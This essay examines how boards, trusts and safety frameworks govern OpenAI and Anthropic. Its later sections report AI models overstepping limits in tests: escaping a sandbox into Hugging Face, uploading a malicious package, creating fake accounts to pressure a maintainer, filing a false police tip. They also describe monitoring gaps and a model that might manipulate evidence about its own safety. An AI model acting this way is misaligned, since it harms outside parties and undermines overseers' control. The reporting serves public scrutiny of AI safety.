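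It also exposes a gap in the case for openness, because publishing a model's weights does not give anyone the chips and data centres to train the next one. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) developed the idea into a legal programme. They found AI markets concentrated at several levels and argued that rules set in advance would probably work better than antitrust suits brought after the harm. But competition policy also has a limit, because ten developers racing one another may be no more careful than three. Schaake thought competition was already pushing companies to outdo their rivals at the public's expense.

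The most conventional lesson was that OpenAI needed an ordinary board, answerable to its investors. *OpenAI's Crisis Is Yet Another Wake-Up Call*, published by the French business school INSEAD in INSEAD Knowledge, came close to this view. It treated the affair as a failure of basic corporate governance, whose purpose is to reduce surprises and handle those that occur. Directors appointed by Microsoft and other investors would hardly have dismissed the chief executive after giving Microsoft, the largest investor, only a few minutes' notice. They might well have avoided the haste that WilmerHale later criticised.

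OpenAI's founders had kept investors off the board because they expected that profit and the mission would one day conflict, and that investors in control would choose profit. Schaake feared that the arrangement's failure would discredit the idea of giving investors less power. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* argued that investors had in effect already won, and that the company Altman returned to pursued only growth. Formally, investors had gained much less, since the nonprofit still controlled the company and Microsoft's new board seat carried no vote.

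## Whether a board or trust can hold an AI company to its mission

The case for open release rests partly on the claim that nobody can rely on an AI company to govern itself, and OpenAI's board is the usual example. The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman as chief executive, and WilmerHale found that they had used it within their discretion. But a board has the practical power to dismiss a chief executive only if the company can carry on without him. OpenAI could not carry on without its staff or Microsoft, and both were ready to work with Altman somewhere else.

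### Why the dismissal did not last

OpenAI's employees stood to gain or lose a lot of money depending on who ran the company. OpenAI paid them partly in equity, which they had few chances to sell, and in November 2023 outside investors were about to buy some of it. After the board dismissed Altman, those investors began to pull out and considered valuing the company's equity at zero, according to the Harvard Law Review's *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025). In February 2024, with Altman back in charge, the investment firm Thrive Capital bought shares from staff at a valuation of $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before.

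People who resign in protest usually give up a salary and have to look for work. Microsoft's offer to hire all of OpenAI's employees removed that risk, so the directors had to take seriously the staff's letter threatening to resign.

Microsoft also supplied the computers. Altman had once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off access to its servers. The directors could appoint a new chief executive, as they did twice that weekend, but they could not replace a supplier on that scale or several hundred AI specialists in a few days.

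The directors could still have refused to give way. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, recount that Jason Kwon, one of Altman's senior executives, told them that it "cannot be your duty to allow the company to die". One director answered that its destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission". That was a defensible reading of OpenAI's founding documents, which put the mission ahead of investors. But letting OpenAI collapse was a poor plan, because the researchers would have continued the same work at Microsoft, whose directors answer to ordinary shareholders. The nonprofit would have lost its control over the technology, and development would not have slowed.

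### Amoral drift

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales had already described how a company can lose its social commitments even when most of its owners share them, a process they called "amoral drift". Suppose a company's shares trade at $100, and a bidder who plans to scrap its expensive pollution controls offers $120. A shareholder who dislikes pollution may well sell anyway. With a few hundred shares out of many millions, she has almost no influence on whether the bid succeeds, so refusing would lose her $20 a share without making the air cleaner. If enough shareholders reason like this, the bidder takes over and scraps the controls.

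Directors who want to stay in charge anticipate a takeover and scrap the controls themselves. Many also believe, wrongly in Hart and Zingales's view, that the law requires them to maximise shareholder value, so the drift can happen without a takeover bid. Hart and Zingales suggested that a founder could resist it by writing the commitment into the company's charter, issuing shares with unequal votes, or putting a board like a charitable foundation's in control. OpenAI had a board of this last kind.

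*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* extends the theory to explain why such a board was not enough. These remedies all protect directors from shareholders, but at an AI start-up the greater danger comes from employees and suppliers with large stakes in future profits, whom the chapter calls "superstakeholders". A salaried employee with no shares tends to want a stable employer, and a supplier waiting for payment wants a solvent customer. Equity gives both a reason to prefer riskier, more profitable plans. Unlike ordinary shareholders, they can also stop the company from working. Start-ups seldom have an alternative to paying in equity, because they lack the cash to pay scarce specialists in full and banks are reluctant to lend to them.

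The events of November 2023 fit this account of power closely. A board with no duty to investors lost to its employees and its main supplier within five days. The account of motive is weaker, and *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* acknowledges that it can only speculate about what happened. The staff had reasons besides money to oppose the board. The directors had given them no example of what Altman had done wrong, and both Murati and Sutskever feared that the company would collapse. If the directors had prepared for Altman's removal and explained their reasons, they might have kept the support of some employees.

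The theory probably underrates ordinary investors as well. Fried and Reiter describe how Thrive and other investors campaigned for Altman's return. These investors had no votes, but their retreat from the share purchase put the employees' money at risk. A board seems vulnerable to pressure from anyone who supplies something the company cannot quickly replace, which for an AI developer includes capital.

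### OpenAI's conversion

In large part to raise capital, OpenAI announced in December 2024 that its for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation in which the nonprofit would hold a significant stake but no longer have control. According to Fried and Reiter, SoftBank had made new funding conditional on OpenAI ending its capped-profit structure.

Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate, requires directors of a public benefit corporation to weigh profit, the company's stated public purpose and the interests of people materially affected by its conduct. The statute does not specify how much weight each should get. If the directors are well informed and have no conflict of interest, a court will uphold their decision unless nobody of sound judgement could approve of it. Only shareholders, not the public, can sue to enforce this duty, and in an unlisted company they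 need at least 2 percent of the shares. The legal form therefore allows directors to put the mission first but rarely compels them to.

OpenAI's version is stricter because public officials intervened. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it operates, supervise charities and had to approve any surrender of the nonprofit's control. After talks with them, OpenAI dropped that part of the plan in May 2025. The two offices let the restructuring go ahead in October on several conditions:

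- The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the company and can remove them.
- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission and ignore shareholders' interests.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safety measures or halt a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board.
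- A majority of the company's directors must be independent of its management.

The foundation received 26 percent of the company and the right to more shares if the company's value passes a set level. Microsoft held 27 percent, and other investors and current and former staff held the remaining 47 percent. The foundation can veto changes to the company's stated purpose and certain major transactions. The other shareholders can remove up to a third of the directors in any year by a two-thirds vote, but the foundation can immediately choose their replacements.

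Formally, this gives the nonprofit about as much power as it had in 2023, and a more explicit duty to use it when safety is at stake. In practice, the balance of power has hardly changed, because OpenAI still depends on specialists who could leave and on computing suppliers. With the profit cap gone, both groups have more to lose from a cautious decision. Nearly the same people, including Altman, sit on the nonprofit and company boards.

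The main addition is the role of the attorneys general, who can step in if the foundation appoints or keeps directors who act against the mission. In 2025 they got OpenAI to abandon a plan that its investors wanted, and the old board never managed anything comparable. But Fried and Reiter doubt that the two offices will always have the will, the means or the political influence to enforce the conditions. Fortune (2026) quoted Fried as saying that if the structure made it hard to list OpenAI's shares at a reasonable price, he would not be surprised if the company asked for changes to the agreement. The conditions also bind only OpenAI. The attorneys general had this leverage because the company had started as a charity, and most of its competitors did not.

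### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic was never a nonprofit, so its founders could choose how far to limit their own control. They made it a public benefit corporation from the start and in 2023 added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members elect most of the company's directors but have no financial stake in it. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who helped design the trust as Anthropic's outside lawyers, set out its terms in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* and reported that the company regarded it as "a kind of modest experiment".

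Anthropic chose the first five trustees. Since then the serving trustees have elected new ones for one-year terms, after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. By October 2026 only one of the original five, the global health executive Neil Buddy Shah, remained. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice whose appointment Anthropic (2026) announced in January, was not on Fortune's October list of trustees. The list named Shah, the national security specialist Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. The fifth seat was empty. Research on companies owned by foundations suggests that they do best when the foundation's directors think of themselves as long-term owners. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* doubts that trustees on one-year terms will think that way.

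The trust's power over the board grew in stages, from one director in five to three in five as Anthropic raised money, and later to four in seven. The trust was due to have the right to appoint a majority by 2025 at the latest, but according to Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, Anthropic announced only on 14 April 2026 that the trust's appointees made up most of the board. One of them, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, so the trust's only actual majority in its first three years lasted a matter of weeks. His seat was still vacant on 7 October, when *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), described a board of six with three of the trust's appointees, on which the chief executive could break a tie.

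Outsiders disagree about which directors the trust chose. Fried and Reiter count Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister, among its appointees in April 2026, but loops infers that common shareholders elected her and that the trust picked Chris Liddell, a former White House official. If Fried and Reiter are right, the trust had given one of its four seats to a co-founder with a fortune in the company's shares.

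Enforcement is a bigger weakness. The beneficiaries of an ordinary trust can take negligent trustees to court. This trust exists for a purpose and has no beneficiaries, so its agreement lets the company and groups of stockholders who have held enough equity for long enough sue instead. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* points out that they might well sue trustees who cost the company money, but they have little reason to sue over a profitable but unsafe product, which is the failure the trust exists to prevent.

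A large enough majority of stockholders can also overrule the trustees by amending the trust without their consent. Morley and colleagues call this power a "failsafe", while Fried and Reiter call it a "kill switch". The required majority grows over time, but Anthropic had not disclosed it when Fried and Reiter wrote in May 2026. They expect the threat alone to make the trust's directors careful not to cross investors. They also think investors would hesitate to use the power if humanity were visibly at risk, because of the public outcry. But disputes about AI safety usually concern uncertain risks, and investors could then tell themselves that the trustees were overreacting.

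The trustees have a broad right to request information from the company, which is one advantage over the situation OpenAI's directors described. The company may refuse in order to protect customers' confidential data or avoid clearly unreasonable expense, and the trustees still have to know what to ask for.

### What the share listing changed

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for the sale, keeps the trust's right to elect and remove a majority of directors. The largest change gives a company belonging to the seven co-founders a single share with 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors. The share earns no money. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that the share lapses once that company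 has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. Until then, public investors hold the other 49.9 percent of the votes and, according to the filing, "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

Anthropic's structure is a thorough defence against the kind of takeover that Hart and Zingales had in mind. In Ortutay's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis uses Twitter to illustrate the problem. Elon Musk's offer was so high that the directors' duty to shareholders would have obliged them to accept it, even if they had thought him the wrong person to run a public forum. Directors of a public benefit corporation have more freedom to refuse, and Anthropic's founders can outvote a hostile bidder in any case. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that when the founders have gone, the board will split into three groups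 that face election in different years, which makes a sudden change of control harder.

The listing does much less about suppliers and staff. Partners such as Amazon and Google hold mostly non-voting shares, but Microsoft did not need votes to defeat OpenAI's board. Anthropic's suppliers have also become bigger owners. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's stock alongside the public sale. Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic with computing equipment and offers to lend it money for the payments, bought about $1 billion. These suppliers fit almost exactly the description of superstakeholders in *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*.

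Employees other than the founders received a special class of shares with votes on limited matters. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). If so, Anthropic has formally given its employees, whose wealth depends on the share price, the kind of power that OpenAI's staff had to improvise.

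Much therefore depends on the founders. Each owned about 240 million ordinary shares, worth nearly $20 billion at the offer price of $83. They have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, which would still leave each with about $4 billion. They may well be sincere, and founders who can't be outvoted are better placed than most executives to accept a loss for the sake of safety. But the public is then relying on seven people's character, much as it was with Altman. The trust is supposed to check them, but Anthropic has used an exemption from the stock exchange's rules to put Daniela Amodei on the committee that handles board nominations. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test will come when the public benefit "becomes costly". So far Anthropic's trustees have not publicly overruled its management on anything that costly.

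### Whether better insulation would be enough

In a May 2024 article for The Economist, *AI firms mustn't govern themselves*, Toner and McCauley concluded from their experience on OpenAI's board that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". They noted that senior safety-focused staff had left OpenAI after Altman's return. Their testimony carries weight because they had believed in the arrangement and tried to make it work. But they had made mistakes of their own in the episode they were judging, and any board would struggle to survive dismissing a chief executive in a rush and without a public explanation.

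Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School reached a similar conclusion within weeks of the crisis, though his argument depends less on what the directors did. Because AI developers need huge sums from investors, he thought that even creative structures would "struggle to tame the profit motive", in a passage that Fried and Reiter quote. If AI could cause a catastrophe, he argued, it needs public governance. This version of the case is stronger because the people whom a catastrophe would harm mostly own no shares and elect no directors, so a company can follow its own rules and still impose a risk that they never accepted. But it assumes that governments will act competently, and Tallarita himself has warned that the attorneys general who police nonprofits are too busy and understaffed to do it well.

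One board's failure does not show that every design will fail. Foundations have controlled successful companies for decades, especially in Denmark, where the Novo Nordisk Foundation appoints most of the shareholder-elected directors of the drug maker Novo Nordisk. Fried and Reiter think the comparison offers little reassurance. The foundation pays for medical research out of the company's profits, so its interests are much the same as other investors'. OpenAI's and Anthropic's missions may require them to give up a profitable product, and very few boards have had to impose such a loss on outside investors.

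Fried and Reiter found one close precedent, Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker in 2000, it agreed to let a self-appointing board protect the brand's social mission. This worked quietly for about twenty years. In July 2021 the board announced, against Unilever's wishes, that the company would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, American states sold Unilever stock, and in 2022 Unilever enabled the licensee to sell the ice cream in Israel permanently. The board's decision had hurt investors and led to the opposite of what the directors wanted. Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI, where Altman stayed and several safety-minded colleagues left. They conclude that boards that answer to nobody may do too much as well as too little.

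Two cases are weak support for a general rule, and the second fits only partly, since the directors did not dismiss Altman over a particular safety decision. Fried has also served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes. The argument is still a useful reminder that insulating directors further from investors does not make them wiser or stop staff from leaving.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* considers paying staff in shares that they receive only if the company meets safety goals. This would weaken the conflict between their wealth and the company's mission, but somebody would have to measure safety, and a researcher's shares might vest after three years while the danger took decades to appear.

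Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, looks instead at the people who inform the board. The leaders of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, serve staggered 14-year terms. The president can't dismiss them at will, and the bank funds itself from the interest on its holdings. OpenAI's internal safety group had none of these protections when Caputo wrote. The chief executive appointed its members after consulting the board, the members rotated every year, and the group could decide that a risk its testers had found needed no action. The board therefore relied for information on people the chief executive had chosen. Caputo proposes that the board ratify their appointments, that the company protect them from dismissal, and that their budget not depend on the company's growth.

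These changes address the board's ignorance of what was going on, which witnesses described at the 2026 trial. They would be worth making even if a board still could not win an open fight with its staff, because directors who learn of a problem early can often deal with it without dismissing anyone. But the Federal Reserve's independence rests on statutes, whereas a company can usually rewrite its own policies. Caputo concedes that AI companies would need outside regulation as well.

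A well-designed board also governs only one company. Fried and Reiter warn that if OpenAI or Anthropic abandoned a lucrative project because it was too dangerous, competitors without such a board would hurry to take it up.

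## Whether AI companies keep their own safety rules

Directors can stop a dangerous project only if someone at the company recognises the danger. Most leading developers have therefore published a safety framework, a policy that sets out in advance which dangerous capabilities the company tests its models for and what it will do when it finds one. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with such a policy in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Some of these practices now overlap with legal duties in California and the European Union, as OpenAI (2026) explained in May, but the companies still write the rules, run the tests and judge the results themselves.

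### Threshold, test and safeguard

The developer first describes a capability that would make a model dangerous, such as helping someone with basic scientific training to make a biological weapon. It then tests new models for that capability. If a model has it, or comes close, the developer must add safeguards before going further.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies this method to biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. It covers only severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sets two thresholds for each danger. A model at the High threshold would make an existing danger significantly worse, and OpenAI may not release it without adequate safeguards. A model at the Critical threshold would create an unprecedented danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development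 because the model could do serious harm before any customer used it.

OpenAI staff begin with automated tests and compare the scores with thresholds they chose in advance. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, which can ask for deeper tests by specialists. The group recommends safeguards, top management accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. Outside experts may give opinions but have no vote.

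### The case of Astra

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their sandbox, a sealed environment, and broke into parts of Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Astra had played no part in the break-in.

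Under OpenAI's rules, a model is rated Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from a general instruction. Astra scored 100 percent on a test of building attacks from known flaws. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI made a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In trials run by specialists, it also broke out of a hardened web browser and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model was Critical, the first it had rated at that level.

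The framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of such a model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused only the activities on Astra that failed to meet stricter security rules. After the Hugging Face break-in, it had also stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a program rewards good results. That pause lasted two weeks and applied to its latest models intended for release. OpenAI held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the new monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing as the activity it monitors.

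Astra's safeguards worked better than those on the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests meant to trick it into helping with forbidden cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for Sol. OpenAI also built a test modelled on the July break-in, with tempting targets placed around a very hard task. Without the usual production safeguards, Sol went after those targets in 56 percent of trials and Astra in none. OpenAI limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning.

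OpenAI found that a model had crossed a line it had drawn in advance, announced it, and accepted a costly delay, which is fairly good evidence that a framework can change what a company does. Toner, the former OpenAI director, called the pause a positive sign and a possible guide for later cases. But in 2025 OpenAI had expected to revise the framework before any of its models became Critical, and on 18 August 2026 it was still only planning the revision. Its staff therefore had to decide what a Critical model needs while a nearly finished one was waiting for release. They asked whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, a standard with no numerical threshold. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also conceded that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol, although other tests showed that Astra was more likely to respect security limits.

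### How the written promises have changed

OpenAI's rules have become stricter in one respect and looser in others. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) rated a model Critical for cyberattacks if it could find and exploit flaws "across all software projects". The 2025 version requires this only for many critical systems, so Astra met a threshold that it might not have met under the 2023 wording. However, OpenAI stopped tracking mass persuasion under the framework. It also dropped the rule that it could release only models whose risk, after safeguards, was "medium" or lower, and develop further only those at "high" or lower. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from April 2025, found the new structure more sensible but concluded that it "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI does not state how sure it must be that the safeguards work.

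The 2025 version also lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

Anthropic went furthest in withdrawing a promise. In 2023 it promised to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind, as quoted by PC Gamer. It removed that commitment in February 2026, in an update to its safety policy that Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* calls the most significant yet. Firstpost reported that Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

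The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July commits the company to delaying a model that could largely automate AI research if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last as long as Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic will also delay such a model if every competitor that has one has strong safety measures and Anthropic's own are weaker. If a careless competitor is close behind, Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" pausing.

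Google DeepMind's original promise was weaker. In *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024), the company promised to pause development or release if safeguards were not ready, or to add protocols such as more precise tests. In Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the rules for accepting a model's risk do not include a pause in development, but they still forbid release until an internal body finds the remaining risk acceptable. That body may take rival models into account. If another public model is equally capable and has few safeguards, Google treats the extra risk from its own release as probably low. Unlike OpenAI's clause, Google's does not require the company to announce when it has used the clause.

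Google's framework also lets the company accept weaker security for a model's weights if it decides that the benefits of publishing them outweigh the risks, so even a model that has reached a dangerous threshold can be released openly. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, judged the latest version an improvement overall because it added lower thresholds and tighter security, but found its governance section thin and its accountability to outsiders limited.

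A serious argument for letting a company's safety commitments depend on what its rivals do is that if a careful company stops while a careless one continues, the careless one sets the pace and the careful one loses the chance to study the strongest models. Anthropic gave this reason for changing its policy, while conceding that the situation had not yet arisen. Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic after it made the original commitments, argued for the rewrite and now considers such specific commitments a mistake. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz says the company abandoned promises that people had relied on.

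Karnofsky is probably right that rules from 2023 suit the models of 2026 poorly. But Anthropic could have made a conditional promise in 2023, and by its own account the old policy applied "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". A promise to pause also matters most when competitors are close, since a company with a comfortable lead can delay without losing much. If several developers adopt such clauses, each can point to another to justify lowering its own standards. OpenAI's duty to keep its standards above its rival's would slow this decline but not prevent it.

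Anthropic took on new duties in return. Every three to six months, it must publish a report on the risks of its models and explain why it thinks the benefits justify them. If its case for going ahead rests largely on what competitors are doing, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report, and since April the trust has been able to demand an outside review. These duties require Anthropic to explain its decisions, and it can meet them without delaying anything.

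In August 2026 Anthropic argued in a 186-page report that its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. The following Tuesday, OpenAI announced that it had paused. The models and circumstances differed, so neither decision proves the other wrong, but it would have been hard to predict from the two companies' safety frameworks which one would pause.

### The closure of safety teams

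Frameworks also depend on staff with the time, computing power and standing to apply them. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, testified in May 2026 that the company told her at the end of 2024 that it would dissolve the team. OpenAI was also disbanding its Superalignment team, which worked on keeping highly capable AI under human control. The Mendocino Voice reports that members could look for other jobs at OpenAI, but Campbell saw none that would let her continue the work she cared about, and she left. She told the court that OpenAI would struggle to fulfil its mission if nobody did such work.

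Under cross-examination she agreed that OpenAI needed enormous computing power to develop commercial products, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". She was one employee, called by Musk's lawyers, and a company can close a team without ending its research. But there is other evidence that the work had lacked support. OpenAI had publicly promised the Superalignment team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023. Four people who worked on or closely with the team told The New Yorker that it received between 1 and 2 percent, in passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*. When Jan Leike, who co-led the team, complained, Murati reportedly told him that the commitment had never been realistic. OpenAI disputes that it reserved its better hardware for profitable work.

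A similar dispute arose in 2026 over OpenAI's Preparedness team, which the 2023 framework had assigned to test for and monitor catastrophic risks. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, within weeks of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI denied this. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, shows that both accounts describe separate leaders for biological and cyber risks. OpenAI added that they all report to its head of safety. Constantin was concerned that no single team now has an overview of all the risks. Dividing responsibility this way may be reasonable in a large company, but it makes it harder for outsiders to tell who is answerable when a test goes wrong.

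### The incidents of 2026

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic also disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) faulted the models despite the configuration error, finding that they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

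On 9 October Anthropic reported a wider set of cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). During tests and internal work, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. In July Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The site's operators marked it as spam, and Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal. But the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (2026). Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

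These disclosures can be read as evidence that self-governance works. The company looked for misconduct by its own models, published embarrassing findings shortly before a share sale, and changed its practice. OpenAI did much the same over Hugging Face, and in November *Managing frontier AI risk* set out its procedures for responding to and disclosing incidents.

The Philadelphia case shows the limit of this reassurance. The police learned that the tip was false only after Anthropic noticed its model's behaviour and reported it, and nobody outside the company can say how many similar actions Anthropic has missed. Counting incidents does not help either, because a developer that watches its models closely will find more incidents than one that does not, and so will look worse.

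Outsiders with access have reported on matters where the public would otherwise have had to trust the companies. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that in one of its own tests in July Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute had given the model internet access and turned off its cyber safeguards. In October METR published the results of a three-week examination of OpenAI's internal monitoring, which found gaps and reported that OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs when the examination began. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement in August that it had concentrated its monitoring on the most advanced of those runs and on internal use of its best models, though the two accounts may describe different dates or systems. OpenAI also announced in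 August that it now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning runs and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as Sol.

### Dissent from inside

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 percent but judged current models low-risk. Anthropic had argued in August that its commitment to safety was unchanged and that its safeguards prevented the behaviour that might call for a pause.

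David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left by early October and described the company's culture as "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports (2026). Outsiders learn much of what they know about OpenAI's models from those reports, so Robinson's criticism deserves attention, but it does not show that any of the reports is false. Several other senior people had left before him. Axios named Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, and Joshua Achiam, who had once led work on the company's mission, but gave no reasons for their departures.

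On 8 October Yoshua Bengio urged people who put safety first to leave the frontier companies altogether, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). It is uncertain whether their leaving would make the companies safer. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI would have lost more researchers without its pause. If he is right, cautious staff can influence a company by threatening to quit, as OpenAI's staff did when they defeated its board in 2023, and those who leave give up that influence. But managers will take the threat seriously only if some people carry it out, and people who have left can usually speak more freely about what they saw.

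### Models that the public has not seen

A company's most capable model is often unreleased. When OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September, it had already resumed a large training run for future versions. Altman said in August that OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", meaning they did not reliably act as their developers intended. Customers and independent researchers cannot test such models, so nearly everything the public knows about them comes from the company.

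The frameworks only partly cover this period. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than it has already described. Outsiders may therefore learn of the danger a month late, and only if Anthropic has recognised it. For models that speed up AI research, Google requires safeguards against misbehaviour before release or high-risk internal use, but not before further development.

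This gap will matter more as companies hand research over to their models. OpenAI announced in September that it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its 2023 framework described how an AI system could improve itself, become better at making improvements, and gain capabilities faster than people can react. A company with such a system might reach superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work) before releasing any of the models along the way.

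Deciding when that process has begun is difficult. Anthropic will consider its threshold for automated research crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. In July 2026 it clarified that the second test is not met if models greatly speed up research while other factors hold the overall pace steady. The definition matters because both of Anthropic's promises to delay apply only beyond the threshold, as does its duty to obtain an outside review when it withholds important information from a public risk report.

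Automation also weakens the evidence a company would use to decide whether to stop. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that AI systems may by then do much of the research behind its risk assessments, and that a misaligned model could manipulate the evidence about its own safety and the training of its successors. A developer can withdraw a released model that misbehaves, but if an internal model has already influenced its successors and the tests they must pass, withdrawing it would not undo the damage, and the company might have no reliable system for finding it.

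There would also be less time to notice. Under OpenAI's framework, one sign of Critical self-improvement is a generation of progress about every four weeks for several months. At that pace, the two-week pause of 2026 would last half a generation, and the two months that passed in the Philadelphia case would be long enough for two new generations of models.

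## Whether open release spreads power over AI

Advocates of open release often argue that publishing weights takes power over AI away from a few companies. They are partly right, because anyone with a copy of an open model can keep using it whatever its developer does next. But power over AI means control of several different things, and publishing weights reduces companies' control of some much more than others.

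A hospital that wants AI to summarise patient notes relies on a chain of companies. One makes the chips, and another uses thousands of them to train a model. Others may sell access to the model, run it on their servers, or write the program doctors use. Google does all of this itself. At each step, the hospital's bargaining position depends on how many alternatives it has.

### Chips and training

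Publishing a model's weights does least to spread control over chips. Nvidia designs most of the chips that train and run AI models, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and an open model needs them as much as a closed one does. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). Even at half a byte per parameter, its weights take up 1.4 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of ten of Nvidia's H200 chips, and processing text takes additional memory.

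Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, note that running and fine-tuning the largest open models takes substantial computing power and expertise. They find this somewhat reassuring because it limits who can misuse such models, but it also limits which hospitals can use them. Small models are much easier to run, and many with fewer than 10 billion parameters need only a single good graphics card. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, tracked about 1,500 open language models and found that models below that size made up roughly three quarters of downloads.

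Open release might indirectly make the chip market more competitive. Cheung and Wang (2026) argue in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that China supports open weights partly because they give Chinese chipmakers a model to optimise for. If that eventually produces a serious competitor to Nvidia, open release will have contributed to it.

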